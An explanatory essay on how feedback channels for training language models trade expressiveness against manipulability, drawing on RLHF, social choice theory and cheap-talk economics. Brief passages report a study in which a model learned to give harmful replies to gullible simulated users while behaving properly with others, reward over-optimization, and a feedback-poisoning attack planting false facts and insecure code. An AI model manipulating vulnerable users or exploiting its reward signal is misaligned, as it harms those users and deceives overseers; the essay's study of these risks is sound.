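# Expressiveness and manipulability of the feedback used to train AI systems

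## How feedback reaches a model, and what can go wrong with it

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. At that stage it often continues a question instead of answering it, so developers train it further on judgements of its answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook named after the best-known method (RLHF), describes three basic steps: developers teach the model to follow instructions, collect people's preferences between answers, and then adjust the model to produce more of what those people preferred.

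Raters, as the term is used here, are the paid annotators, ordinary users and AI models that judge a model's outputs. They can only report what they think in the form the developer offers, such as two buttons, a scale or a text box. A feedback channel consists of that form and the route by which the judgement enters training. The channel's message space is the set of answers it accepts.

A feedback channel's expressiveness is how much of what an honest rater knows or wants it can convey. Its manipulability is how far someone can move the trained model toward their own ends by sending dishonest feedback. Both honest and dishonest raters can say more with a text box than with two buttons, so more expressive channels may also be more manipulable.

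### One answer, five judgements

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a wool jumper, and it gives a polite answer with five steps. The first four (blot, rinse in cold water, dab on wool detergent, dry flat) are sound. The fifth recommends chlorine bleach, which dissolves wool, for any stain that remains. A rater who knows this could report the error using any of five common forms of feedback.

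| Form | The rater's message | What it records | What it drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Down | Disapproval | The reason, the degree, the four good steps |
| Choice between two answers | The other one | An order between these two answers | The reason, the size of the gap, whether either answer is any good |
| Grade from 1 to 5 | 2 | A degree of quality | The reason |
| Yes or no on a named criterion | "Is every step safe for wool?" No | One specific fault | Everything the criterion does not mention |
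| Paragraph of critique | See below | The fault, its cause, a remedy, what to keep | An exact weight for each point |

The critique might read: "Keep steps one to four, which are right. Step five would destroy the jumper, because chlorine bleach dissolves wool. If the detergent doesn't remove the stain, tell people to take the jumper to a dry cleaner. I would also cut the two opening sentences, which only thank the user for the question."

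A choice between two answers is ordinal feedback, which ranks the answers but doesn't show how much better one is. Lambert points out that the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the other, so if both answers recommend bleach, the rater still picks one. A grade is, at least in principle, cardinal feedback. If raters use the scale the same way, a 2 for the wool answer ("partially correct but confusing or incomplete", on the scale Lambert gives) should be comparable with a 4 for an answer about tax. But *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) notes that grading each answer alone makes it hard to separate answers of similar quality.

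A rating on a named criterion does record a reason, but whoever wrote the question chose that reason. If no question asks about wool, a rater who knows that bleach damages it can't record that. The critique, which is text feedback, loses the least information, but a reader still has to guess that the bleach matters far more than the thank-you sentences.

The expressiveness of feedback depends on the task as well as the form. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines it by how well the feedback communicates what the human intends. When the human only needs to report whether a sum is correct, for example, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down loses no information.

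### From the judgement to the model

Most training on pairwise choices relies on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of three gives 95%. Developers then build a reward model, usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one score for any answer. They fit it to the recorded choices by minimising −log P for the choice each rater made. If the reward model scores the chosen answer three points above the other, this loss is about 0.05 and the correction is small. If it scores the chosen answer three points below, the loss is about 3.05 and the correction is large.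 The formula uses only the gap between scores, so adding ten points to both wool answers would not change the loss. The reward model therefore learns which answer is better, but not whether either is good enough.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) states the usual objective as the average score minus a penalty that grows with the statistical distance between the current chatbot and the version from before this stage. The penalty is there because the reward model is only a proxy for the raters. With enough optimization against a proxy, its score keeps rising while real quality falls, a failure known as over-optimization.

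Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can also train a model directly, without a reward model. Ethayarajh and colleagues' method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), does this without needing pairs of answers. For each rated answer, KTO calculates how much more likely the current model is to produce it than the starting model was, then compares the result with a baseline for how far the model has drifted overall. A thumbs-up pushes the answer above the baseline, and a thumbs-down pushes it below. Blunt changes to the model gain nothing because they raise the baseline too, so the model has to learn what sets the approved answers apart.

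Developers often train on which answer got the higher grade and discard how much higher it was. Lambert describes a simple practice of pairing the highest-graded answer to a question with a random lower-graded one and training on the pair. In Anthropic's early work on Claude, raters marked the strength of their preference between two answers on an eight-point scale, but the developers reduced these ratings to a binary signal before training the reward model, so the interface captured more detail than the training used.

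Named criteria usually come in lists called rubrics. Lambert gives the example of a request for five museum artifacts with ten criteria, from "exactly five distinct artifacts" to clear organisation. An AI judge checks an answer against the list, and the result becomes the reward. Much of the appeal of AI raters is their low cost. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more, while one from a strong AI model costs less than a cent.

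There is no single standard way to train a model on written critiques. In *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of reward methods, Wu (2025) calls them more expressive than scores but notes that some training algorithms cannot use them without extra processing. The crudest processing turns the text into a number. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a sentiment classifier that maps a remark to −1, 0 or +1. The whole paragraph about the jumper would then be reduced to −1, which carries no more information than a thumbs-down.

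Other methods keep more of the feedback's content. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, show the critique to the model, let it try again, and use the second attempt to train how it answers the first time. A critique can also become an instruction. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Coach*, have a feedback model condense its assessment into general advice, add the advice to the prompt of a copy of the model, and train the original to answer as the advised copy would. Anthropic's Constitutional AI starts from a written list of principles, and an AI judge chooses between answers using a principle from the list. Anthropic has also experimented with principles written by outside groups, which amounts to feedback on the instructions themselves.

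### How much a message can carry

By information theory, a feedback channel with M possible answers carries at most log₂ M bits per message, where one bit is the information needed to settle a yes-or-no question with even odds. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down therefore carries at most 1 bit, as does a choice between two responses (1.6 bits if the rater may declare a tie). A grade from 1 to 5 carries at most 2.3 bits. The eight-point scale could carry 3 bits, but training kept only 1.

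Text can carry far more information than a score. Ye and colleagues compare a score from 1 to 10, which carries at most 3.3 bits, with a text of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) drawn from a vocabulary of 150,000, which comes to about 17,600 bits. They call this an encoding capacity and say that the usable information can be far smaller because language is redundant. The 50-word critique of the wool answer would carry 250 bits if context narrowed each word to 32 equally likely candidates, or 5 bits a word.

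Narrow channels also carry less information than they could. If 95 of every 100 ratings are thumbs up, the average rating carries less than 0.3 bits out of a possible 1. Bits also measure only the amount of information, not its usefulness. A critique can contain two hundred bits that reflect only the rater's phrasing, without mentioning the bleach.

### Honest error and dishonest signals

Plenty of bad feedback is sincere. Someone who has never washed wool may give a thumbs-up to an answer that wrongly recommends bleach, because the answer is clear and confident. *Fool Me, Fool Me (2024)* found that users often preferred inaccurate answers. Its suggested remedies include checking users' choices before training on them and giving priority to users who pass a reliability test. Both suit users who are trying to judge answers accurately, but a reliability test is weaker against someone who answers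 its questions truthfully and lies afterwards.

Dishonest signals can come from a strategic rater, from an attacker, or from the trained model itself.

A strategic rater has real preferences but misreports them to get a better result. Suppose four raters have given the wool answer a 5, and the developer trains on the average. A fifth rater thinks it deserves a 3. An honest 3 would bring the average to 4.6, while a 1 would bring it to 4.2, which is closer to what she believes is right. If she gives a 1, she is exaggerating, because she truthfully reports that the answer deserves a lower score but overstates how much lower. She could not exaggerate if she had only two buttons, because they would not record the strength of her view.

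An attacker sends feedback only to plant a behaviour, not to express a judgement. This is usually called poisoning, which means adding dishonest examples to the training data. It can work even through one-bit feedback. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes a user who needs only prompts and votes to get a model to produce false facts and insecure code.

A model in training can corrupt its feedback even when every rater is sincere. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reports training runs with simulated users, including users of a therapy chatbot, in which only 2% were gullible or over-dependent enough to approve of harmful replies. The model learned to give harmful replies to those users and to behave properly with the vast majority. The experimenters wrote the gullibility into the users' descriptions, so the result shows that a model can learn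 to target a group that small, but not how common such users are in real life.

*Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes a subtler mechanism. Raters choose among answers that the model itself produced. If its better answers also tend to promote a brand, raters pick them for their quality, but the recorded choice omits the reason, so the reward model can learn to favour both quality and the brand.

None of this requires the model to intend anything, and "dishonest" fits it only loosely, but it still differs from honest error. A rater who knows nothing about wool will make some mistakes through ignorance alone. Training exposes the model to that ignorance thousands of times and reinforces the answers that happen to exploit it.

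### The size of a message and its influence

A channel with few bits can still give a dishonest sender considerable power, because the number of possible messages does not determine how much influence the training procedure gives each one.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that picking one of N finished models conveys at most log₂ N bits, so picking among eight conveys at most three. This bound limits the information in the choice but not how much the choice matters, since, as they note, a single bit can decide between a perfect candidate and a poor one.

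Their experiments also use random rewards, which carry no information about which answers are correct. Two versions of the open model OLMo-2, one from the end of its main training and one from slightly later, were trained on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, over 16 runs. When the later version had written the answers, accuracy on maths problems rose by an average of 2.9 percentage points for the earlier version and 13.7 for the later one. When the earlier version had written them, the later version's accuracy rose by only 4.5 points on average across those 16 runs, although in the best run it rose from 13.5% to 80%. These runs show that the same answers and rewards can affect two models very differently, but since nobody was trying to direct the effect, they are not evidence that someone providing feedback could do so.

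Developers also choose how much influence each rating has. When a dataset has one thumbs-up for every ten thumbs-down, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend counting each thumbs-up 10 to 15 times as heavily as each thumbs-down. They also prove that, under a mild condition, a rated answer's influence on the model approaches zero as the answer moves very far above or below KTO's baseline. The same rating may therefore count fully or hardly at all, although raters always have the same two buttons.

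Written feedback can vary just as much in how strongly it affects a model. If a classifier reduces a long critique to a score of −1, the critique has the same effect as one thumbs-down. A dozen-word sentence added to a list of principles may affect thousands of comparisons, because an AI judge applies it repeatedly. So if a text box proves easier to abuse than a pair of buttons, the cause may be that text can express more, or that the developer gave each message more influence on training.

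A fair comparison of feedback formats therefore has to keep each rater's weight in training the same while enlarging the set of messages raters can send, from thumbs up or down to grades, or from grades to text. This is difficult because there is no agreed way to weigh a thumbs up against a paragraph. With the same training procedure and the same group of raters, a few of them dishonest, the comparison should measure how much better the resulting model serves the honest raters and how much further the dishonest ones can move it from where their honest reports would have left it.

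Feedback is not necessarily easier to manipulate when raters can send a wider range of messages. If the procedure treats the old messages exactly as before and everyone else sends the same feedback, the new messages can only add to a dishonest rater's options. But honest raters can use the new messages too, and a strategic rater may find that a fuller truthful report already gets her most of what she was lying for.

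## What comparisons cannot convey, even with honest raters

If every rater is honest, any gap between what a rater thinks and what reaches the training data comes from the form of the feedback.

Rounding accounts for some of that gap. If a rater's opinions of many answers are spread evenly from 0 (useless) to 1 (ideal), and she reports each one by choosing among k equal steps, a reader's best guess for each opinion is the middle of the reported step. The variance of an even spread is its width squared divided by 12, so it is 1/12 for all her opinions and (1/k)²/12 within one step. Her reports therefore leave 1/k² of the variance unexplained, which is 25% with two steps, 4% with five and 1% with ten.

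Going from two buttons to five grades recovers most of what is lost to rounding, and further grades add little. But 25% is the best case for two buttons, because it assumes that half her ratings are positive. If she gives a thumbs-up to everything above 0.05, 95% of her ratings are positive and the buttons leave about 86% unexplained.

Choices between two answers also have no common scale across prompts, so wins on two prompts look the same in the data even if one matters a thousand times more.

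### Identical clicks, different models

Suppose a developer must choose between two versions of a chatbot that differ on only two prompts. Version 1 gives sound advice about the wine-stained wool jumper but writes a dull birthday poem. Version 2 recommends bleach for the jumper but writes a good poem. Ana wears a lot of wool and rarely wants a poem. Ben writes greeting cards for a living and owns no wool.

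| Rater | What the better jumper answer is worth | What the better poem is worth | Better version overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 1 | Version 1, by 9 |
| Ben | 1 | 10 | Version 2, by 9 |

Ana and Ben both choose version 1 on the jumper and version 2 on the poem. Any procedure that works only from those choices must give them the same version, which is wrong for one of them. Repeating the same two comparisons would not help, however many times they were collected.

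Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, use this construction to prove more generally that no algorithm, however many comparisons it has, can find the most preferred available model for every set of available models and every possible preference. They assume that the comparisons are error-free and between answers to the same prompt, and that the preference between whole models can be written as a sum of scores over prompts. The proof concerns only the developer's preference, so it does not depend on disagreement between people. Ana and Ben represent two preferences the developer might have.

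The result holds only when there is a real trade-off. If the developer could train a version that gives both sound laundry advice and a good poem, the comparisons would be enough to find it. Whitfill and Slocum looked for trade-offs in a training run with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. They followed 100 held-out examples and found that 27% had a higher loss at the end than at the start, although the average loss improved.

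The proof also doesn't cover ordinal questions that compare improvements across prompts, such as "Would you rather have the jumper advice fixed or the poem improved?" Ana and Ben would answer this differently, even though they only have to rank the two changes, not say how much each matters. The problem therefore comes from comparing answers only within a prompt, which is how developers usually collect comparisons.

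### Asking for amounts

Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask raters how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. If people value each dollar equally, $5 is worth five times as much as $1, whereas a grade of 5 need not be five times as good as a grade of 1. Five labellers made more than 25,000 of these hypothetical judgements and reported that each took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. Whitfill and Slocum then modified DPO to fit how much raters would pay as well as which answer they preferred.

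The paper's closest test of the Ana and Ben problem used two models that differed on just three prompts, few enough for labellers to say which whole model they preferred. Over 401 cases, the version trained on payments favoured the preferred model 90.3% of the time, and ordinary DPO, which is trained on comparisons, did so 83.3% of the time. The theorem guarantees that comparisons sometimes fail, but they usually picked the right model in this small setting.

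In a simulation with known true scores, training on the size of each gap produced an average score about 50% higher than training on its direction. With real payments the results were more mixed. Both methods picked the preferred answer in about 51% of held-out pairs. When Whitfill and Slocum weighted each pair by the stated payment, the payment-trained model scored 56.7% and the other model 52.8%, but on pairs that differed in style it scored only 55.6% to the other's 66.7%. This is roughly what one would hope for from a method that gives more weight to the prompts that matter, since it gives up some accuracy on style to do better on the high-payment pairs. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that measures wins against GPT-4, the payment-trained model won 5.9% of comparisons and DPO won 3.8%, both low rates.

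Asking raters for amounts also causes problems. Whitfill and Slocum put labellers on a common scale by dividing each person's payments by that person's standard deviation. This removes the effect of differences in wealth, but also any real difference in how much people care. AI raters may not have stable amounts to report. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), Ford, Bahk and colleagues asked language models what a person would pay for various items. If the answers were consistent, the difference between two such payments would match the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping the items. They conclude that no single utility function can faithfully summarise the models' answers. Raters can instead give less precise labels, such as "slightly better" and "much better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes reward models that predict the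 strength of a preference to within one level about 85% of the time.

### How much a compromise can lose

*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) bounds how much worse the wrong model can be, which Whitfill and Slocum's theorem leaves open. It treats a pretrained model as a fixed set of "circuits", or ways of answering, and further training as learning which circuit should handle which query. The model can't tell every query apart, so it must treat many alike. The training algorithm gets unlimited, error-free comparisons between any two circuits on any query.

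They then treat the queries as voters and the circuits as candidates. Here is their simplest example with numbers filled in, for a model that can't distinguish three queries and must answer all of them in the same way:

| Way of answering | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Specialised | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cautious | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

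The cautious way is the best overall, though it comes first on none of the queries. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that a Bradley-Terry reward model with unlimited data and no limits on the scores it can assign ranks answers by how often they beat a random alternative, which is the voting rule called the Borda count. The direct way wins four of its six contests and the cautious way three, so the reward model ranks the direct way higher. A different rule applied to the same comparisons wouldn't fix this. If the cautious way were worth only 0.05 on query 3, every comparison would come out the same, but its total would drop to 1.85 and the direct way would be the right choice.

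Zhao and colleagues prove that something like this can happen to any pretrained model under any training algorithm. When queries far outnumber both the circuits and the categories the model can distinguish, there is always some objective on which the trained model falls short of the best reachable model by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of circuits.

The proof randomly assigns the queries to k groups, so that no routing available to the model can separate them well. Each group has a different top-ranked circuit, and the algorithm chooses a routing from the rankings alone. Among the queries that the model treats alike, it must use at least one of these k circuits at most 1/k of the time. The proof then makes that circuit very valuable for the queries that rank it first and gives all circuits nearly equal value for the other queries, without changing any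 ranking. The best routing therefore achieves about k times the value of the one the algorithm chose. The argument works for k up to about the square root of the number of circuits.

With 100 circuits, the factor would be around 10, up to a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. This isn't a forecast for any real chatbot, because there is no agreed way to count a model's circuits and the proof uses the objective that is worst for the algorithm in question.

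Zhao and colleagues offer a possible example from practice. Reasoning models often backtrack to check or correct earlier steps, which wastes effort on many individual problems but may be worthwhile across all of them. For each of 50 questions, they paired a correct solution that backtracked with a correct one that didn't, and had the AI model Gemini 2.0 Pro act as the rater. It preferred the solution without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. But because both solutions were correct, the rater saw the extra work of backtracking without seeing any wrong answers it might prevent. As a remedy, Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier result in voting theory that a few cardinal questions keep the worst-case loss below a constant factor. The number of questions needed grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of circuits.

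### Reading strength from noise

Both theorems assume that raters always give the same answer to the same comparison. Real people's answers vary, and if they vary as the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, how often A beats B shows how much better A is. The gap between them is then log(P / (1 − P)), where P is the share of choices that A wins.

This would distinguish Ana from Ben. The better poem is worth one point to Ana, so if asked repeatedly, she would pick it 73 times in 100, but she would choose the bleach only about once in 22,000 times. Ben's choices would show the opposite pattern. The developer could work out both sets of values without asking either of them for an amount.

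The method needs repeated choices, but Whitfill and Slocum point out that real datasets typically contain only one comparison for each pair of answers. A reward model can partly make up for this by pooling similar pairs, but strong preferences remain hard to measure. A gap of five points produces one reversal in about 150 choices and a gap of ten produces one in about 22,000, so a developer would need several hundred choices to tell them apart.

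The formula also depends on a correct explanation of why raters' choices vary. Whitfill and Slocum compare two improvements: correcting an obvious spelling mistake and replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. Raters would choose the better answer nearly every time in both cases, so the formula would assign them similarly large gaps. But how consistently raters choose an answer may mostly reflect how easy the difference is to see, rather than how much it matters.

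Even knowing the noise model may not be enough. In a variant that Zhao and colleagues analyse, the chance of choosing A is A's value divided by the sum of the two values. A win rate of 75% then fits values of 0.9 and 0.3 or 0.09 and 0.03 equally well, so the developer can't tell high-stakes queries from low-stakes ones. They prove that the worst-case loss under this variant grows at least in proportion to the number of circuits.

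### When raters differ

So far the choices have come from one rater, or from raters who all want the same thing, but developers usually pool single comparisons from many people, who may want different things. Halpern and colleagues show that pooled win rates can't reliably identify the answer with the higher average value, even when there are only two answers, unless win rates rise linearly with the difference in value between the answers. The Bradley-Terry curve flattens at the top, so even if every person follows the formula exactly, someone who cares ten times as much doesn't move the win rate ten times as far.

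Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much can be lost this way. They represent how much each user values each answer as a number between 0 and 1, and multiply the gaps in the formula by a number β, which measures how consistently people choose. If a user picks the worst possible answer over the best possible one 1% of the time, β is about 4.6.

Suppose 1,000 such users compare answers from a long list, one of which is special. For 187 users, the special answer is worth 1 and the rest are worth nothing. For the other 813, the special answer is worth nothing and each of the rest is worth 0.1. The 187 choose the special answer almost every time, while the 813 only mildly favor the others, so the two effects cancel and every answer wins half its comparisons. Even unlimited data would look like coin flips, and no rule could find the special answer except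 by luck. Yet its average value is 0.187, about 2.3 times the 0.081 average for each of the others.

Gölz and colleagues call the worst such ratio a method's distortion: the best achievable average value divided by the average value of the trained model. They prove that when each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 2.34 for β = 4.6. The bound rises without limit as users become more consistent, because a perfectly consistent user clicks the same way whether the preference is faint or strong.

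Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound exactly. It skips the reward model and looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats in head-to-head choices. Standard RLHF does worse. When β is large, its distortion is at least about β if the model may move any distance from its starting point, and can grow exponentially in β if that distance is limited. In the proof of exponential growth, the reward model scores two answers mostly by how each fares against a third that is very common in the comparison data. The trained model has to stay close to a starting version that almost never gives the third answer, so it must choose between the other two using scores that depend little on how they compare with each other.

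These are worst cases, and distortion was much lower in one test on real ratings. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, turned 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees into one simulated comparison per person, without noise, a setting in which the bound gives no guarantee. They measured distortion for the worst-served of six overlapping groups, defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise. Nash learning, which serves everyone the same mix, had an average distortion of 1.28 for that group, and a method that took account of group membership reduced it to 1.08. Serving the four coffees at random scored 1.12, so the worst-served group did worse with a single mix learned from pooled comparisons than with a random choice. Very high distortion was never very likely in this test, because there were only four coffees and a rule kept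 every mix fairly close to random.

Developers can recover some of the missing information without changing the rating interface. One comparison per person can't distinguish a population that doesn't care from one split evenly between strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that linking two comparisons from each person is enough to identify the full mix of preferences, under mild structural conditions. Asking for the best of three answers can do the same in some models, and the time a person takes to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

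### What an explanation can save

Text feedback raises a different theoretical question, which is how fast a system can learn from it. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that never sees a score and must improve using remarks on each attempt. In the paper's main example, the learner must find a hidden solution of L steps, with S options for each step. The table also gives figures for five steps with ten options each.

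| Feedback on each attempt | Difficulty grows with | Five steps, ten options | Possible messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether all the steps are right | S^L | 100,000 | 2 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | S × L | 50 | 6 |
| A correction of the first wrong step | L | 5 | 46 |
| The full solution | Constant | 1 | 100,000 |

Difficulty here means roughly the length of the longest series of attempts in which each one could still teach the learner something about the score that earlier feedback hadn't. With only pass-or-fail feedback, the learner has to try whole combinations. If the feedback also shows where the first mistake is, the learner can settle step one in at most ten attempts, then move on to step two.

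Most of the saving comes from having six possible messages instead of two, and a menu could offer those six as easily as a text box. Pass or fail is also an unusually weak baseline. If the learner instead received a grade from 0 to 5 for the number of correct steps, it could change one step at a time, check the grade, and need at most 46 attempts. So the exponential gain comes from feedback that breaks the task into parts, and numerical feedback can sometimes do that too.

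Explanations don't always help. If the task has only one step, "step one is wrong" adds nothing to "wrong". Random remarks make the difficulty infinite, and Xu and colleagues note that learning is impossible if the feedback is unrelated to the score. They prove that learning from text is no harder than learning from scores when the remarks let the learner distinguish any two theories of the task that imply different scores. A critique that never mentions the bleach doesn't meet that condition, and a thumbs-down would be more useful.

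The theory also assumes that the learner can work out which scores a hypothesis about the task implies and check whether a remark fits that hypothesis. Finally, it assumes that remarks fit the truth, on average, at least as well as they fit any alternative. A rater who misreports could break this last assumption. Xu and colleagues' algorithm beat simpler prompting at Battleship and Minesweeper, but that experiment compared ways of using text feedback and did not test whether text works better than scores.

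Their model has one true solution, whereas Ana and Ben already agree about which answer is better on each prompt. If Ana explained in a critique why bleach ruins wool, a model would learn that fact faster. Her critique would help the developer choose between the two versions only if she also wrote how much the jumper matters to her compared with the poem, and if the training procedure could turn her words into a number.

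## Models of communication with people who want to sway the outcome

Ana has a reason to exaggerate how much the jumper matters to her. If she expects the developer to weigh her numbers against Ben's, she does better by writing that good wool advice is worth 100 to her instead of 10. Ben has the same reason to exaggerate the value of poems.

Economists study this problem with models of cheap talk, messages that take no effort to send and that nobody can check. Most feedback on chatbots is cheap talk, since a false thumbs-down takes no more effort than a true one. The receiver in these models knows what the senders want, interprets their messages accordingly and then decides what to do. Economists look for an equilibrium, a way of sending messages and a way of interpreting them such that neither side could do better by changing alone.

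### One adviser who wants a little more

The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). Suppose a developer sets how many warnings a chatbot attaches to laundry advice, on a dial from 0 (none) to 1 (one for every step). The right setting is equally likely to be anywhere on the dial, and only a textile expert knows where. She owns a dry-cleaning shop, so she wants the dial set a fixed amount b above the right setting. The developer knows about the shop. Each of them loses the square of the distance between the actual setting and the one they prefer.

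The expert can't credibly name a number. If the developer believed her, she would add b to the truth, and if the developer subtracted b to correct for this, she would add 2b, and so on. But she may be able to name a range credibly, because ranges are coarse and naming the next one up could move the dial further than even she would like.

When she names a range, the developer sets the dial at its middle. At the boundary between two ranges, the expert must be indifferent between the two resulting settings, or she would name the wrong range for some states near the boundary. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, works out this condition and finds that each range must be 4b longer than the one below it. If there are N ranges and the shortest has length w, their lengths add up to

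Nw + 2N(N − 1)b = 1,

so w can be positive only if 2N(N − 1)b is below 1.

With b = 0.05, three ranges give 0.6, which is allowed, and four give 1.2, which isn't. The three ranges run from 0 to 0.13, from 0.13 to 0.47 and from 0.47 to 1, and the developer responds with settings of 0.07, 0.30 and 0.73. If the right setting is 0.13, the expert wants 0.18, which is halfway between the developer's first two settings. These messages account for 81% of the variance in the right setting, while an honest expert using three equal ranges would account for 89%. Giving the biased expert a text box would add no information, because the developer could still learn only which of the three ranges applied, however she phrased her advice.

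With b = 0.25, even two ranges are too many, because 2 × 2 × 1 × 0.25 is exactly 1 and the product must be less than 1. The expert therefore can't tell the developer anything, even though both want a higher setting when wool needs more warnings.

These are upper limits. Every cheap-talk model also has an equilibrium in which the sender babbles and the receiver ignores her. Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, give reasons to expect a more informative outcome. They show that, in a class of models where higher states lead to higher messages, and under a standard technical condition, repeated adjustment by both sides leads to a single informative outcome.

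### Many raters with a small say each

Feedback usually comes from many people, whose biases may differ. *Communication for Public Goods* (Kawamura, 2008) models n people who each have a preferred setting for the same dial. Their preferences are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The decision-maker wants to please all of them, so she sets the dial to the average of what she believes they prefer. With only one person, there would be no conflict, so that person would tell the truth and get the setting he asked for.

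Now let there be six, one of whom prefers 0.6. His message has a weight of 1/6, and as far as he knows the other five average 0.5. If he reports 0.6 and the developer believes him, he can expect a setting of

0.6/6 + (5/6) × 0.5 = 0.517.

He would have to report 1.1 to bring the expected setting up to 0.6, so he reports 1, the maximum. In general, a person who prefers θ would like to report 0.5 + n(θ − 0.5), which multiplies his distance from the middle by n, the number of people. If the developer believed all six people's reports, five-sixths of them would want to report an end of the scale. Only someone at exactly 0.5 would have no reason to lie. Kawamura proves that, for this reason, full honesty is never an equilibrium with two or more people.

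A yes-or-no question removes the problem. Suppose the developer asks whether the dial should be above the middle. People who truthfully answer yes prefer 0.75 on average, and those who answer no prefer 0.25, so she counts each yes as 0.75 and each no as 0.25. If six people answer, each can expect a setting of 0.542 if he says yes and 0.458 if he says no. Someone who prefers 0.52 does better by saying yes, even though 0.542 is higher than he wants. Someone who prefers 0.95 also says yes, and has no way to ask for a higher setting.

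For n people, the two expected settings are 0.5 + 0.25/n and 0.5 − 0.25/n. These are equally far from 0.5 for any n, so everyone above 0.5 does best by saying yes and everyone below it by saying no, as long as nobody has an individual bias like the dry cleaner's.

### What extra options add

Kawamura lets people choose from more than two messages. He finds equilibria with any number of ranges, including infinitely many, and proves that both the decision-maker and the raters do better on average when there are more ranges.

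People on the boundary between two ranges must again be indifferent. If dⱼ is the position of the j-th boundary relative to the middle of the dial (negative below it, positive above), his condition simplifies to

dⱼ₋₁ + dⱼ₊₁ = (4n − 2)dⱼ.

In the best equilibrium for n people, each boundary is r times as far from the middle as the next one out, where r is less than 1 and solves r + 1/r = 4n − 2. For six people, r is about 0.046, so the lowest range runs from 0 to 0.477, and infinitely many tiny ranges cluster around 0.5.

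The share of variance that the messages leave unexplained is the sum of the cubes of the ranges' lengths. (A range of length L leaves L² of the variance among the people in it, who are a share L of the total.) On each side of the middle the lengths are (1 − r)/2, then r times that, then r² times that, and so on. Adding the cubes on both sides gives

(1 − r)³ / 4(1 − r³) = (n − 1)/(4n − 1),

which leaves 3n/(4n − 1) explained. That is 86% for two people and 78% for six, and it falls towards 75% as the group grows. The yes-or-no question explains 75% for a group of any size. Solving the same boundary condition for three and five options fills in the rest:

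| Options | Everyone honest | Two strategic people | Six strategic people | 1,000 strategic people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 89% | 84.0% | 78.1% | 75.0% |
| 5 | 96% | 85.7% | 78.3% | 75.0% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 85.7% | 78.3% | 75.0% |

The figures in the honest column come from the rounding loss, which is 1/k² for k options. Going from two options to five gains 21 percentage points when raters are honest and about 3 when six of them are strategic. Nearly all of that smaller gain comes from adding a single neutral option.

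Kawamura also gives the boundaries between answers on a five-option questionnaire running from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". With six people, they are 0.477, 0.499, 0.501 and 0.523. About 95% of people therefore choose one of the two end options, 4% choose plain "agree" or "disagree", and 0.2% are neutral. A developer who understands this reads "strongly agree" as a preference of 0.76, almost the same as the 0.75 she would infer from a simple yes. Even with two people, 83% choose an end option.

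The model is least realistic for large groups, because it assumes that the developer already knows how preferences are distributed. The average of a thousand independent preferences is then almost certain to be close to 0.5, so she could set the dial there without asking anyone. Kawamura addresses this with a second version, in which nobody knows where the group's preferences are centred or how widely they spread. Each person takes his own preference as a clue to everyone else's, so he expects less opposition and exaggerates less, by a factor of (n + 1)/2 instead of n. People still wouldn't be fully honest, but the yes-or-no question still works. Kawamura found the finer equilibria too complex to solve in this version, so it has no equivalent of the table.

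### Reading the scale literally

In equilibrium, then, extra answer options never hurt, though at some point they stop helping. This result assumes that the developer discounts strong answers by the right amount. Real training procedures may not discount them at all, in which case a reward model fitted to inflated ratings learns to reproduce the inflation.

If the developer takes answers on a continuous scale at face value and the n raters exploit this fully, her squared error against the average preference is ((n − 1)/n)² times what it would have been if she had asked nobody. That is 69% for six people and 98% for a hundred. A developer who correctly discounts their answers reduces this to 22% for six people and 25% for a hundred. With a yes-or-no question, the figure is 25% for groups of any size, whether people are honest or strategic, and the developer doesn't need to know which they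 are. But she has to read a yes as 0.75. If she read a yes as 1 and a no as 0, she would do no better than by asking nobody.

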